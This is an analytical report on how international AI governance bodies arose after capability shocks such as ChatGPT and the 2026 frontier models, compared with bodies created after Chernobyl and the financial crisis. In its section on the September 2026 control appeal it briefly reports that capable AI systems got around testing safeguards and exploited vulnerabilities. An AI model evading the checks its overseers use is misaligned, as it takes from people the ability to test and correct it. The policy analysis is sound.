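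A Secretary-General can propose such a framework but cannot create one. Guterres also has little time left to press for it, since his term ends on 31 December 2026. Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) notes that he has become more vocal about AI as his term nears its end. His successor can quietly drop the deadline.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

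Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in Shanghai in July 2025, days after the Trump administration published a plan to support American AI exports. In June 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China was speeding up the organisation's creation and invited every country to join, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). A month later 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Its headquarters are provisionally planned for Shanghai.

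So far the organisation has a signed agreement, a first group of members and a likely home, but neither Brookings nor Capelouto mentions a budget, staff or any work it has done. China released a plan for international AI cooperation at the same Shanghai conference, covering areas including computing, open models and security governance. A Chinese government agency produced the plan, so it isn't evidence that the new organisation is functioning.

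Its purpose also differs from that of the AI safety institutes. President Xi Jinping said it would help to align global rules and technical standards. He also called for open-source AI and spoke against "placing one country's security over that of others". The appeal was well timed, because the American order against Anthropic's models in June had also cut off governments and companies abroad, and countries that depended on American AI had just seen how quickly they could lose it.

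Kyle Chan, an expert on Chinese technology whom Capelouto quotes, thinks China's moves are symbolically important but that its AI diplomacy doesn't "have much substance". The US State Department warns that partnership with China leads to dependence on Chinese infrastructure and poor technical standards. The department is not neutral, but several officials from developing countries also told Capelouto they were wary of depending on Chinese models.

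Guterres attended the Shanghai conference and argued that a handful of countries or companies should not govern AI, as UN News' *Guterres* (2026) reports. China says it supports the UN's leading role, so the new organisation may complement the UN's work, but it could also become the centre of a rival group. The United States has its own initiative, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by the end of June. China and the United States said in May 2026 that they would work together on AI guardrails, but they have released few details.

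### ChatGPT's influence and the question of power

ChatGPT probably influenced the UN panel and Dialogue more than the other initiatives. Governments were planning the Global Digital Compact before ChatGPT's release, but prime ministers were already discussing generative AI when the UN's advisory body started work. The panel and Dialogue grew out of that body's recommendations. Without that attention to AI, the UN might still have created something similar, but probably several years later.

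The Council of Europe's convention would exist without ChatGPT. ChatGPT and the bodies founded after its release influenced the convention's definition of AI and some of the texts its drafters consulted, but there is no good evidence that they sped up the negotiations. China's organisation is only distantly connected to ChatGPT. Its timing and purpose have more to do with competition between China and the United States, and with many countries' wish not to depend on either.

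The convention comes closest to giving anyone power over developers, because a government that ratifies it accepts a legal duty to address the risks from private companies. The government still chooses the measures, and any penalty for a company would come from national or EU law. The EU already has power over developers under the AI Act. The UN panel can publish evidence and the Dialogue can bring governments together, but neither can inspect a model or delay its release.

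The Security Council could in principle order states to act against a developer. But the United States and China, which together hold about 90% of the computing power that the UN panel counted, can each veto such an order.

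## Did other leaps in AI capability have the same effect?

No other leap in AI capability has yet led to the founding of international bodies, as ChatGPT's release did. AlphaGo in 2016 and DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 drew worldwide attention, but governments mostly responded by trying to catch up. GPT-3, released in 2020, went largely unnoticed outside the field. The models of 2026 have come closest to repeating the events of 2023. By early December they had led to a declaration signed by nine governments and a serious proposal for a new body, but not to a new institution.

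| Shock | Public visibility | Who felt threatened | Proposals ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Very high in East Asia, lower elsewhere | South Korea and China, which feared falling behind | Plans to fund research | National strategies |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | Low | Hardly anyone in government | Few about language models | No body |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Very high | Governments worried about their industries, later also about catastrophe | OECD principles, a British language-model programme, ideas for testing | Institutes, summits, Hiroshima Process, Network |
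| R1, January 2025 | Very high for a few weeks | American companies, investors and officials | Investment plans, limits on Chinese technology | Investment, bans on the app |
| Models of 2026, from April | High, especially among officials | Governments and central bankers, then American allies | Many, including compulsory testing | A declaration and several proposals so far |

### AlphaGo and the fear of falling behind

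In March 2016, DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had its program AlphaGo play Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in Seoul. AlphaGo won by four games to one. Go is a board game with far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. Many specialists had thought such a result was about ten years away.

The South Korean government announced about 1 trillion won for AI research within days, although some of that money may already have been planned. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Officials had started work on the plan before that match, so AlphaGo probably strengthened an existing case for it.

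Neither South Korea nor China responded by proposing an international safety body. Winning a board game harmed nobody and did not point to a product that ministers might have to regulate. The obvious lesson for both governments was that a foreign company was far ahead.

In September 2016 Google, DeepMind, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to discuss good practice. But no government belonged to it, and there is little reason to think that AlphaGo led to its founding.

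### GPT-3, the advance that few people saw

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than OpenAI's previous language model. It could write plausible prose and attempt a new task after seeing a few examples. Researchers saw it as a large advance, but most other people never used it because OpenAI at first gave access only to developers who applied.

GPT-3's release in June 2020 did not lead to any international body. The Global Partnership on AI began that same month, but Canada and France had been planning it since 2018. The European Commission's draft AI Act, published ten months later, still dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, so GPT-3 had evidently not made general-purpose models a political subject in Brussels.

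GPT-3 had a delayed effect on specialists. It helped prompt Britain's AI Council to ask for a national programme on language models in December 2022, and the council used GPT-3 as its example. ChatGPT's release then made ministers interested in the proposal.

These two cases are the most useful of the five to compare because their technology was similar. ChatGPT ran on an improved version of GPT-3, and the largest difference for the public was that anyone could try it. The comparison is fairly good evidence that visibility matters. But governments in mid-2020 were also dealing with the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and might have ignored a popular chatbot too.

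### DeepSeek and the turn to competition

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many mathematics and programming tests, and anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek's app soon reached the top of Apple's American download chart. On 27 January, the chip designer Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

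R1 was a shock that most newspaper readers heard about. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices. These national measures addressed privacy and security, and none created a way for governments to work together.

It is harder to say whether DeepSeek pushed governments towards competition or whether they were already moving that way. The Paris summit three weeks later marked a shift from worrying about regulation to investing in innovation, according to Global Relay's *From AI safety to AI action*. But France had chosen the word "action" for the summit's name before R1 appeared. On the day R1 was released, Trump took office and cancelled Biden's executive order on AI. The next day, too soon for R1 to have been the inspiration, he announced Stargate, a plan by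 OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

DeepSeek probably sped up the turn to competition. It gave people who wanted fewer rules a concrete example of what could be lost to China. It may also have influenced the June 2025 decision to have CAISI examine the AI of America's adversaries. A shock like this can change an existing institution even when it doesn't lead to a new one.

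### Mythos and the American export controls

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, frightened governments for a more specific reason than ChatGPT had. It could find serious flaws in widely used software, which mattered directly to the safety of banks, hospitals and armies. John Kirton, who directs a University of Toronto group that has followed the G7 for decades, writes in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026) that all G7 leaders were shocked at how vulnerable their cybersecurity was.

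At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, also warned the G20 group of large economies that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

The US government had acted alone by then. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary 30-day review of certain frontier models before release. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went much further and placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Future of Life Institute, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national worldwide, including its own non-American staff. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

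The reported reason was that Amazon researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

The US government had kept two leading models off the market for less than three weeks. None of the bodies founded since 2022 has done anything comparable. But this was a national act under US export controls, and it depended on Anthropic being an American company, so Britain or Kenya could not have done the same. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) describes access to powerful models as "becoming a governance decision", and in June the US government made that decision on behalf of all other governments.

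Kirton notes that the ban gave America's allies a second shock. (He describes it as an executive order signed by Trump, apparently confusing the controls with the order of 2 June.) The allies had already worried about what Mythos could do in the wrong hands, and now they also had to worry about losing access to it. The European AI Forum, an industry group, demanded an immediate summit on AI sovereignty and complained in *No surprise, no wake-up call — this is the reckoning* (2026) that Europe "relies on US providers and hopes it will be fine". The group's members would gain from public investment in European AI, but many governments had the same worry.

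### "Trusted partners" at Évian

The G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, France, a few days after the ban began. On 17 June they had lunch with about a dozen technology executives, including Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI. According to Kirton, this was only the second G7 summit to include a formal session with private companies, after one with internet executives in 2011.

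President Emmanuel Macron asked for wider access to Mythos, arguing that Europe needed it to defend its energy, water and health networks. The compromise under discussion was a "trusted partners" scheme. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* explains that chosen countries or companies would get access to the most advanced American models if they accepted conditions on use and oversight. The United States would decide which conditions were good enough.

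Such a scheme could improve safety somewhat, since access would depend on careful use. But it would mainly control who gets a powerful model, and would not settle whether the model was safe to build. It would also divide America's allies into those it trusted fully and those it trusted less, as Al Majalla points out. The leaders promised closer ties on AI, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, but Al Majalla gives no list of partners or start date. Two weeks later the United States lifted the controls, which removed the most urgent reason to agree on a scheme.

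Two people with knowledge of the lunch told CNBC that Amodei and Hassabis had called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards. Altman proposed an international forum for testing models. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the coalition but that the meeting produced no binding commitments.

Kirton had been more hopeful the day before. He thought the companies could persuade Trump that America needed its allies' help to stay secure and ahead of China, and he noted that G7 members had kept 74% of their past promises on AI and quantum technology. That record is respectable, but modest promises are easier to keep than a promise to let other countries help decide which American models can be sold.

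### The companies ask for a slowdown

The companies' requests became stronger over the summer. In June Anthropic said that slowing global AI development would probably be good if it were possible, and OpenAI joined its call for an international watchdog. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic based its view on internal evidence of models helping to train their successors. By July Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each publicly proposed a plan for regulating frontier AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) finds that all three wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release, and a single American-led body to set standards and restrict dangerous models. They disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, as the American aviation regulator can ground an aircraft.

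In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. An Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, had also published a warning about the speed of development. Trump strongly opposed the executives, according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026).

Other leaders took the warnings seriously because of who gave them. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the news agency NTB that if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in. NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that he contacted colleagues abroad before the UN General Assembly.

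On 21 September Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the Finnish president's website. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around the safeguards used in testing and exploited vulnerabilities. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined at the launch, according to the Finnish president's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later the group included 21 countries and the European Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The group wanted compulsory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Canada was among them, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026), while the United States rejected regulation.

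In 2026, as in 2023, a surprising model came out, people who understood the technology then warned about it in public, and heads of government took up the warning some months later. At Bletchley in 2023, governments had acknowledged a danger and agreed to study it, but in the September 2026 appeal, leaders went further and called for tests that companies could not refuse.

The signatories also differed in what they feared, since they could point to things AI systems had already done as well as predictions. None of these incidents was a disaster, but some people would call them warning shots, and they made 2026 a less pure example of a capability shock than 2022.

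### Canada's technology stability board

The most developed proposal for a new body came from Canada. In mid-September Prime Minister Mark Carney backed a worldwide body for "technology stability", similar to the Financial Stability Board. The G20 created that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to coordinate the work of finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Its recommendations are not legally binding. Carney once chaired it, and Bailey does now.

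Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with G20 countries on 18 September and with G7 counterparts on 22 September. He says in The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) that the board would evaluate AI models before their release. The Financial Stability Board, on which it would be based, has a less direct role, because it doesn't inspect individual banks or approve their products. The new board would also need to get unreleased models from companies or from the governments that control access to them. In two years, the Network hasn't gained that kind of access for its members as a group.

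The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026) quotes Solomon describing Canada as "advocating alongside our partners". In November, Carney made the broader case for coordination in Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders were meeting. He proposed methods for monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents. He had met President Xi Jinping the day before, and the two agreed to strengthen cooperation. But EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) notes that the Canadian account of their talks includes no mechanism or timetable.

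On 3 December Solomon was still saying that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*), so the board remains a proposal. The G7 will probably be a difficult place to pursue it in 2027, when the United States holds the presidency.

### The Paris declaration of 9 November

Macron gathered about 50 people, many of them by video, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. They agreed on a text that the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

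The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories, with ten companies and four research or civil society groups. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine governments. It omitted the civil society groups and the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which left nine companies. According to the Canadian version, the declaration was still open to new endorsements, which accounts for the added governments, but neither government explained the omissions.

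The nine companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta. Google's absence is notable because Hassabis had asked for independent testing in July and supported the call for a slowdown in September. The governments of the United States and China did not sign either. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Germany, Italy, India and South Korea were also not on the Dutch list.

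The signatories made three main commitments:

- They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse and loss of control. They will publish test results that are not sensitive in a standard format, and create a shared public store of testing tools and results.
- Developers will disclose what their models can do and the known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and have ways to shut a model down, even during training or internal use.
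- Governments and companies will share information on serious incidents and set up early warnings. Governments will also give whistleblowers confidential channels.

Under the Paris declaration's promise on shutdown, a company must be able to stop a model even if only its own staff use it. Most earlier texts did not cover such models. The Council of Europe's convention largely exempts research, and the Network's first joint tests used models that were already public. However, the declaration doesn't say when a company must stop a model, whereas in Seoul the companies had promised not to develop or deploy one if they could not keep its risks below a limit.

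The signatories also promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", but a company has nothing to comply with in a country that has no such standards. They agree only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

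Past experience supports the complaint. Mistral AI signed in Paris, but by late 2025 it had not published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. The declaration has no deadline, no budget and no office to check whether signatories keep their promises.

The declaration does give existing bodies more to do. The signatories cite the Hiroshima Process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork, and want the Network to help make test results comparable between countries. Governments had none of this to build on in 2023. Britain hopes to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). It will hold the presidency that year, so the declaration may have a sponsor with some influence over what follows.

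### Where the measures of 2026 stand

| Measure | What it is | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | National act | Lifted on 30 June |
| American review before release | National act | Ordered on 2 June, voluntary for companies |
| "Trusted partners" | Proposal | Discussed at Évian, with no binding commitments |
| Coalition led by the United States | Proposal by company heads | Supported by Canada at Évian, with no binding commitments |
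| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Joint appeal | Backed by 21 countries and the European Commission by 22 September |
| Technology stability board | Proposal | Canada still pressing for it on 3 December |
| Paris declaration | Voluntary commitments | Signed by nine governments, with no permanent office |

None of these is an institution. China's World AI Cooperation Organization comes closer, since 29 countries have signed its founding agreement, but China proposed it nine months before Mythos appeared. The UN scientific panel also predates Mythos.

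It is too early to conclude that the shock of Mythos in 2026 failed. Eight months after its release, governments have a declaration and a proposal for a board. At the same point after ChatGPT's release, the Hiroshima Process had begun and Britain had announced a summit, but no AI safety institute existed. By Birkland's rule of thumb, the effects of Mythos could still be appearing in April 2028.

### Why ChatGPT led to institutions and the others did not

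Public attention seems to help, as the contrast between GPT-3 and ChatGPT suggests, but it is not enough. AlphaGo and R1 also drew plenty of attention, yet governments did not see either as a shared danger. Each looked like a victory for another country's industry, and the natural response to that is to invest in one's own.

ChatGPT also looked like this at first, and British ministers turned to safety only after the warnings of spring 2023. A new model can lead to new institutions only after people have interpreted it, and they can see the same model as a reason to race or to reach an agreement. Mythos has given governments reasons for both. The flaws it found gave them a common problem, while the export controls reminded America's allies how much they depended on Washington.

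A prepared proposal also needs someone who can carry it out. In 2023 Britain could turn its taskforce into an institute without anyone else's consent. Many more proposals were ready in 2026, but the important ones needed American consent because most of the leading developers are American. The Biden administration had been willing to found its own institute and connect it to others, but the Trump administration attended the Paris meeting without signing the joint statement.

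Earlier success may make new bodies less likely. Governments already have testing institutes, a network, a summit series and a code of conduct, so a new shock will not lead them to create those again. The remaining steps, such as compulsory testing or an agreed point at which development must stop, are harder. A shock as strong as ChatGPT's release could therefore lead to fewer new bodies in 2026 than in 2023.

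### How little five cases can prove

AlphaGo and R1 did not produce international institutions, so not every highly visible leap in AI does. Five cases are too few to establish what does produce them, because there are more plausible causes than cases. Visibility, fear of catastrophe, ready proposals, an ambitious host and a willing American president were all present in 2023, and that one success can't show which of them were necessary.

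The cases are not independent either. ChatGPT was built on GPT-3, and the governments that reacted to Mythos had already seen the response to ChatGPT in 2023. The answer also depends on which leaps count as separate cases. GPT-4 could be one, and it may have contributed more to the Bletchley summit than ChatGPT did. The models of 2026 could count as several.

Judging who felt threatened is the weakest part of the comparison. The main evidence that South Korea saw AlphaGo as a competitive threat is that it responded by funding research, which is also what the threat is supposed to explain. Interviews with officials, or cabinet papers written before the decisions, would be better evidence.

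## How do these bodies compare with those that disasters produced?

The bodies founded after ChatGPT are about as strong as the Basel Committee or the IAEA was at the same age, and much weaker than the nuclear conventions of 1986 or the Financial Stability Board. Disasters explain only part of the difference. Governments have agreed some binding treaties without a disaster, and have done very little after some disasters. Where they did act quickly after a disaster, they usually already had an organisation, and often a draft.

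### Treaties that did not wait for a disaster

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and the agency began work in 1957. No reactor accident prompted the proposal, but it was only partly a case of foresight, because the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 had shown everyone what nuclear energy could do. The bombing alone had not been enough to create an international body. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. Eisenhower's version had more success partly because it offered governments the help they wanted with nuclear power.

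Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. They banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and let each other's observers inspect any station at any time. Their scientists had just worked there together during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, and the seven governments with territorial claims preferred to set them aside. The treaty had no permanent secretariat until 2004, so an agreement without one is not always weak.

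The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is harder to classify. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Chemical companies resisted regulation for years. In March 1985 governments adopted a convention in Vienna, promising research and cooperation but no cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to phase them out completely.

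The ozone hole had no identifiable victims, but it was physical damage that scientists could measure. It therefore falls somewhere between a capability shock and a disaster.

In all three cases, governments could agree without giving up much they valued. The IAEA's members expected nuclear assistance in return for accepting controls, nobody had an industry in Antarctica to protect, and DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, expected to sell substitutes. Limits on frontier AI would require the United States and China to hold back a technology that both consider central to their economies and militaries. The precedents show that foresight can produce binding treaties, but they give less reason to expect one on frontier AI.

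### Shocks that changed little

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. The United States rewrote its safety rules, and American plant operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Other governments studied the accident and reviewed their emergency plans, but they signed no treaty. The damage had stayed in the United States, which seemed able to fix the faults by itself.

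Some of this work became useful later. From 1982 the IAEA sent teams to review plant safety when governments asked, and after Chernobyl the American operators' institute served as the model for a worldwide association.

In May 2017 WannaCry, a malicious program that locks a computer's files and demands a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Chatham House researchers put the cost at £92 million for Britain's National Health Service and around $8 billion worldwide. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks. Internationally the attack changed very little, which the researchers attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared plan, though it did help states agree that attacks on hospitals are unacceptable.

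COVID-19 did far more damage than any other shock discussed here. Estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) run from 19 to 36 million. The World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. But Chatham House found that the agreement's guidance on critical matters, such as fair access to vaccines, is either missing or non-binding. Governments had argued over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and WHO had no power to make them cooperate.

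Fukushima is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that a disaster's severity determines the international response. The March 2011 accident in Japan has the same top rating on the international scale as Chernobyl, and IAEA members again responded through the agency, but they adopted only a non-binding action plan. One reason may be that they had already agreed to the easier binding measures after Chernobyl.

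Simon MacDougall of the data company ZoomInfo made the general point at a 2026 conference in Dublin that it is "not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that he thought timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine also matter.

### Five conditions for an agreement

Comparing cases like these suggests five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a shock:

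- An international body with the right expertise already exists and can bring governments together.
- People can establish what caused the harm.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments see cooperation as being in their interest.
- Somebody has a workable remedy ready.

Chatham House has a similar list, but is stricter on the third point. It expects lasting reform mainly when a crisis harms all the major powers equally, because otherwise some can blame others or see an advantage in it.

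The table scores six shocks. The scores are judgments, and someone else might reasonably change several of them.

| Shock | Existing body | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned interests | Remedy ready | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | Little need seen | For national use | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Not at first | Yes, expected | Yes | Yes | Binding cuts in CFCs |
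| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on warnings and aid | Yes | Two binding conventions |
| WannaCry, 2017 | No | Yes, after some months | Yes | No | Yes, a software update | Clearer norms |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes, but weak | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Agreement with weak duties |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Partly | No harm to trace | No | Partly | For testing only | Institutes and forums, no treaty |

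Existing institutions were only partly equipped to respond to ChatGPT's release. The OECD had AI principles and staff to work on them, and the G7 could start talks within months, but no international body in 2022 could test a frontier model. By contrast, when Chernobyl exploded, the IAEA already employed nuclear experts and people who could draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union was a member.

The condition of clear attribution hardly applies to ChatGPT's release. Everyone knew which company had made ChatGPT, but there was no accident to investigate. A real AI disaster might not meet the condition either. After the Chernobyl explosion, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, and Moscow soon had to admit where it came from. If AI systems caused a financial panic, by contrast, investigators might have to work out whether the cause was a faulty model, a careless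 bank, an attacker or several models reacting to one another.

ChatGPT spread across borders within days, but countries could handle most of the problems it caused at first on their own. Italy's data protection authority blocked it for about a month in spring 2023 over privacy, without needing anyone else's consent. Sweden could not block the fallout that reached it from Chernobyl in 1986.

Governments' interests aligned only partly. The United States, China and the EU could all sign a warning at Bletchley because they gave up little by agreeing to study a danger. They did not agree to limit development, and the United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips only a year earlier.

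Testing was a remedy that governments could fund right away, since developers and a few outside researchers already tested models for dangerous abilities and governments could hire people to do the same. But nobody had an equivalent of the substitutes for CFCs, which let people keep their refrigerators without damaging the ozone layer. Governments also had not agreed on how much risk would justify stopping a model.

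ChatGPT's release met none of the five conditions fully and three of them partly. One would expect such a shock to produce research and meetings but no treaty, and it did. The match is less impressive than it seems, because anyone scoring the shock today already knows the result. The ozone case also shows that a treaty can succeed without all five conditions, since diplomats signed the protocol before scientists had settled what caused the hole.

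### Why the nuclear conventions came so quickly

Governments adopted the two nuclear conventions five months after Chernobyl, but the preparation had taken much longer. In *Multilateral conventions*, a review the IAEA published in 1987, Watanabe traces it to 1959, when the agency drew up a plan for helping members after radiation accidents. Four Nordic countries signed an assistance agreement with the agency in 1963. In June 1982 a group of experts recommended closer cooperation. Guidelines on emergency assistance followed in 1984, and the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) came out fifteen months before the explosion.

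After it, the agency's board asked government experts to turn this work into treaties. Experts from 62 countries produced both drafts within five weeks.

Under the notification convention, a state must warn others of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border. Under the assistance convention, states tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send. By August 1987 nearly 70 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, had signed or ratified the notification convention. Kyrgyzstan joined it as recently as September 2025.

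The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted after Chernobyl, came into force in about a month, partly because it needed the consent of only three states. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications. More than two years after it opened for signature, it had one. Even allowing for the different thresholds, states were much more enthusiastic about the nuclear convention.

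The 1986 conventions are also narrower than their reputation suggests, since neither sets rules for how governments build or run reactors. *Chernobyl*, a note in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, recommended extending the reporting duty from accidents to lesser incidents. A binding convention on the safety of civil nuclear plants came only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and carries no penalties.

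For AI, the closest equivalent of the 1986 conventions would be a duty on governments to report serious incidents. This would not stop a company from building anything, yet governments have no such duty. The nine governments that signed the Paris declaration in November 2026 promised only to share information voluntarily.

### The board that came out of the financial crisis

The FSB also had a head start, because rich countries had founded its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in 1999. In April 2009, with banks still in trouble around the world, the G20 leaders relaunched it as the FSB, with more members and a broader mandate. They endorsed its charter in Pittsburgh that September (FSB, 2009). The FSB had a permanent office almost at once, with a full-time secretary general and an enlarged secretariat in Basel, and its members accepted obligations such as keeping their financial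 sectors open and transparent (FSB, 2009).

In November 2011, less than three years after the relaunch, the board published its first list of banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system. According to Chatham House, a bank's place depends on its score, and banks that pass certain thresholds automatically face closer supervision and must hold more capital. No AI body has a comparable system, because each company sets its own thresholds under the commitments made in Seoul.

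Like the AI bodies, the FSB depends on its members to carry out what they agreed, and they have become slower to do so. In the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, reported "a concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years". Reform of the derivatives markets was largely complete, but countries had still not fully applied Basel III, the bank capital rules that the Basel Committee agreed in 2010. In 2026 the FSB planned to look for the causes of the slowdown (FSB, 2026).

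The 2008 financial crisis wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values, yet within fifteen years it had lost some of its influence on governments. Although a disaster can give a new body a strong start, it can't keep members interested.

The board has now taken up AI. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned the G20 about frontier AI and asked banks and their technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at many firms at once, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026). Finance is one of the few fields where officials already know whom to contact if AI causes a crisis.

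### The bodies side by side

The table applies the signs of durability and substance to all six. Each date is the year in which the body or agreement began.

| Body or agreement | Office and money | Members | Legal force | Access to what it deals with | Clearest effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network, 2024 | Britain coordinates, no common budget | 10, without China | None | Through members' own agreements with developers | Shared testing methods |
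| AI summits, 2023 | None, each host pays | No fixed membership | None | None | Twelve companies published safety frameworks |
| Hiroshima Process, 2023 | OECD staff run the reporting | G7, with 66 members in its Friends Group | None | Companies' own accounts | 35 reports for 2026 |
| Nuclear conventions, 1986 | IAEA staff | 136 parties to the notification convention | Binding on states | States must report accidents | Hard to measure, since few accidents cross borders |
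| Basel Committee, 1974 | Secretariat in Basel | 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions | None | Members supervise banks at home | Wide adoption of the 8% capital rule |
| FSB, 2009 | Secretariat in Basel | G20 countries and others | None | Members regulate finance at home | Tougher rules for the largest banks |

The differences in legal force shown in the table matter less than one might expect. Only the nuclear conventions bind states, but nearly every country with large international banks adopted the Basel Committee's nonbinding capital rule.

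The column on access helps to explain why. Members of the Basel Committee had authority over banks at home, so once they agreed on a rule, each could help to impose it there. If the Network agreed on a safe level of risk, few of its members could require developers to respect it. The EU's AI Office can enforce the AI Act, but the British and American institutes test models because companies let them.

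This suggests that laws within a few countries may strengthen the Network more than a treaty would. If Britain, Japan and the United States gave their institutes legal powers over developers, the Network could become something like the Basel Committee without changing its own status. That would again depend mainly on Washington.

### At the same age

Comparing bodies that are two or three years old with today's Basel Committee is unfair. The committee took thirteen years to produce its capital rule, even though a bank failure had prompted its founding.

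The IAEA had an even worse start. In *Looking back*, an insider's account written for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, Fischer lists four tasks Eisenhower had in mind for it: reducing the superpowers' stocks of bomb material, distributing that material for peaceful use, making sure nobody diverted it to weapons, and serving as the world's centre for nuclear information. By 1957 none looked likely to happen soon. In 1958 the board met six or seven times, often for a week of bitter argument over matters such as who should represent China. The French governor reportedly called the whole enterprise premature.

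The agency survived by finding other work, such as technical help for developing countries and research on the uses of radiation. It made its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. The American and Soviet positions on inspections began to converge only in 1963, and the agency introduced two comprehensive inspection systems between 1964 and 1971. By 1987 it had agreements with 96 states.

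Three years after its founding, the IAEA had not carried out any inspections. In their first years, the Network ran three joint tests and the British institute tested 16 models. By this standard, the AI bodies have done fairly well.

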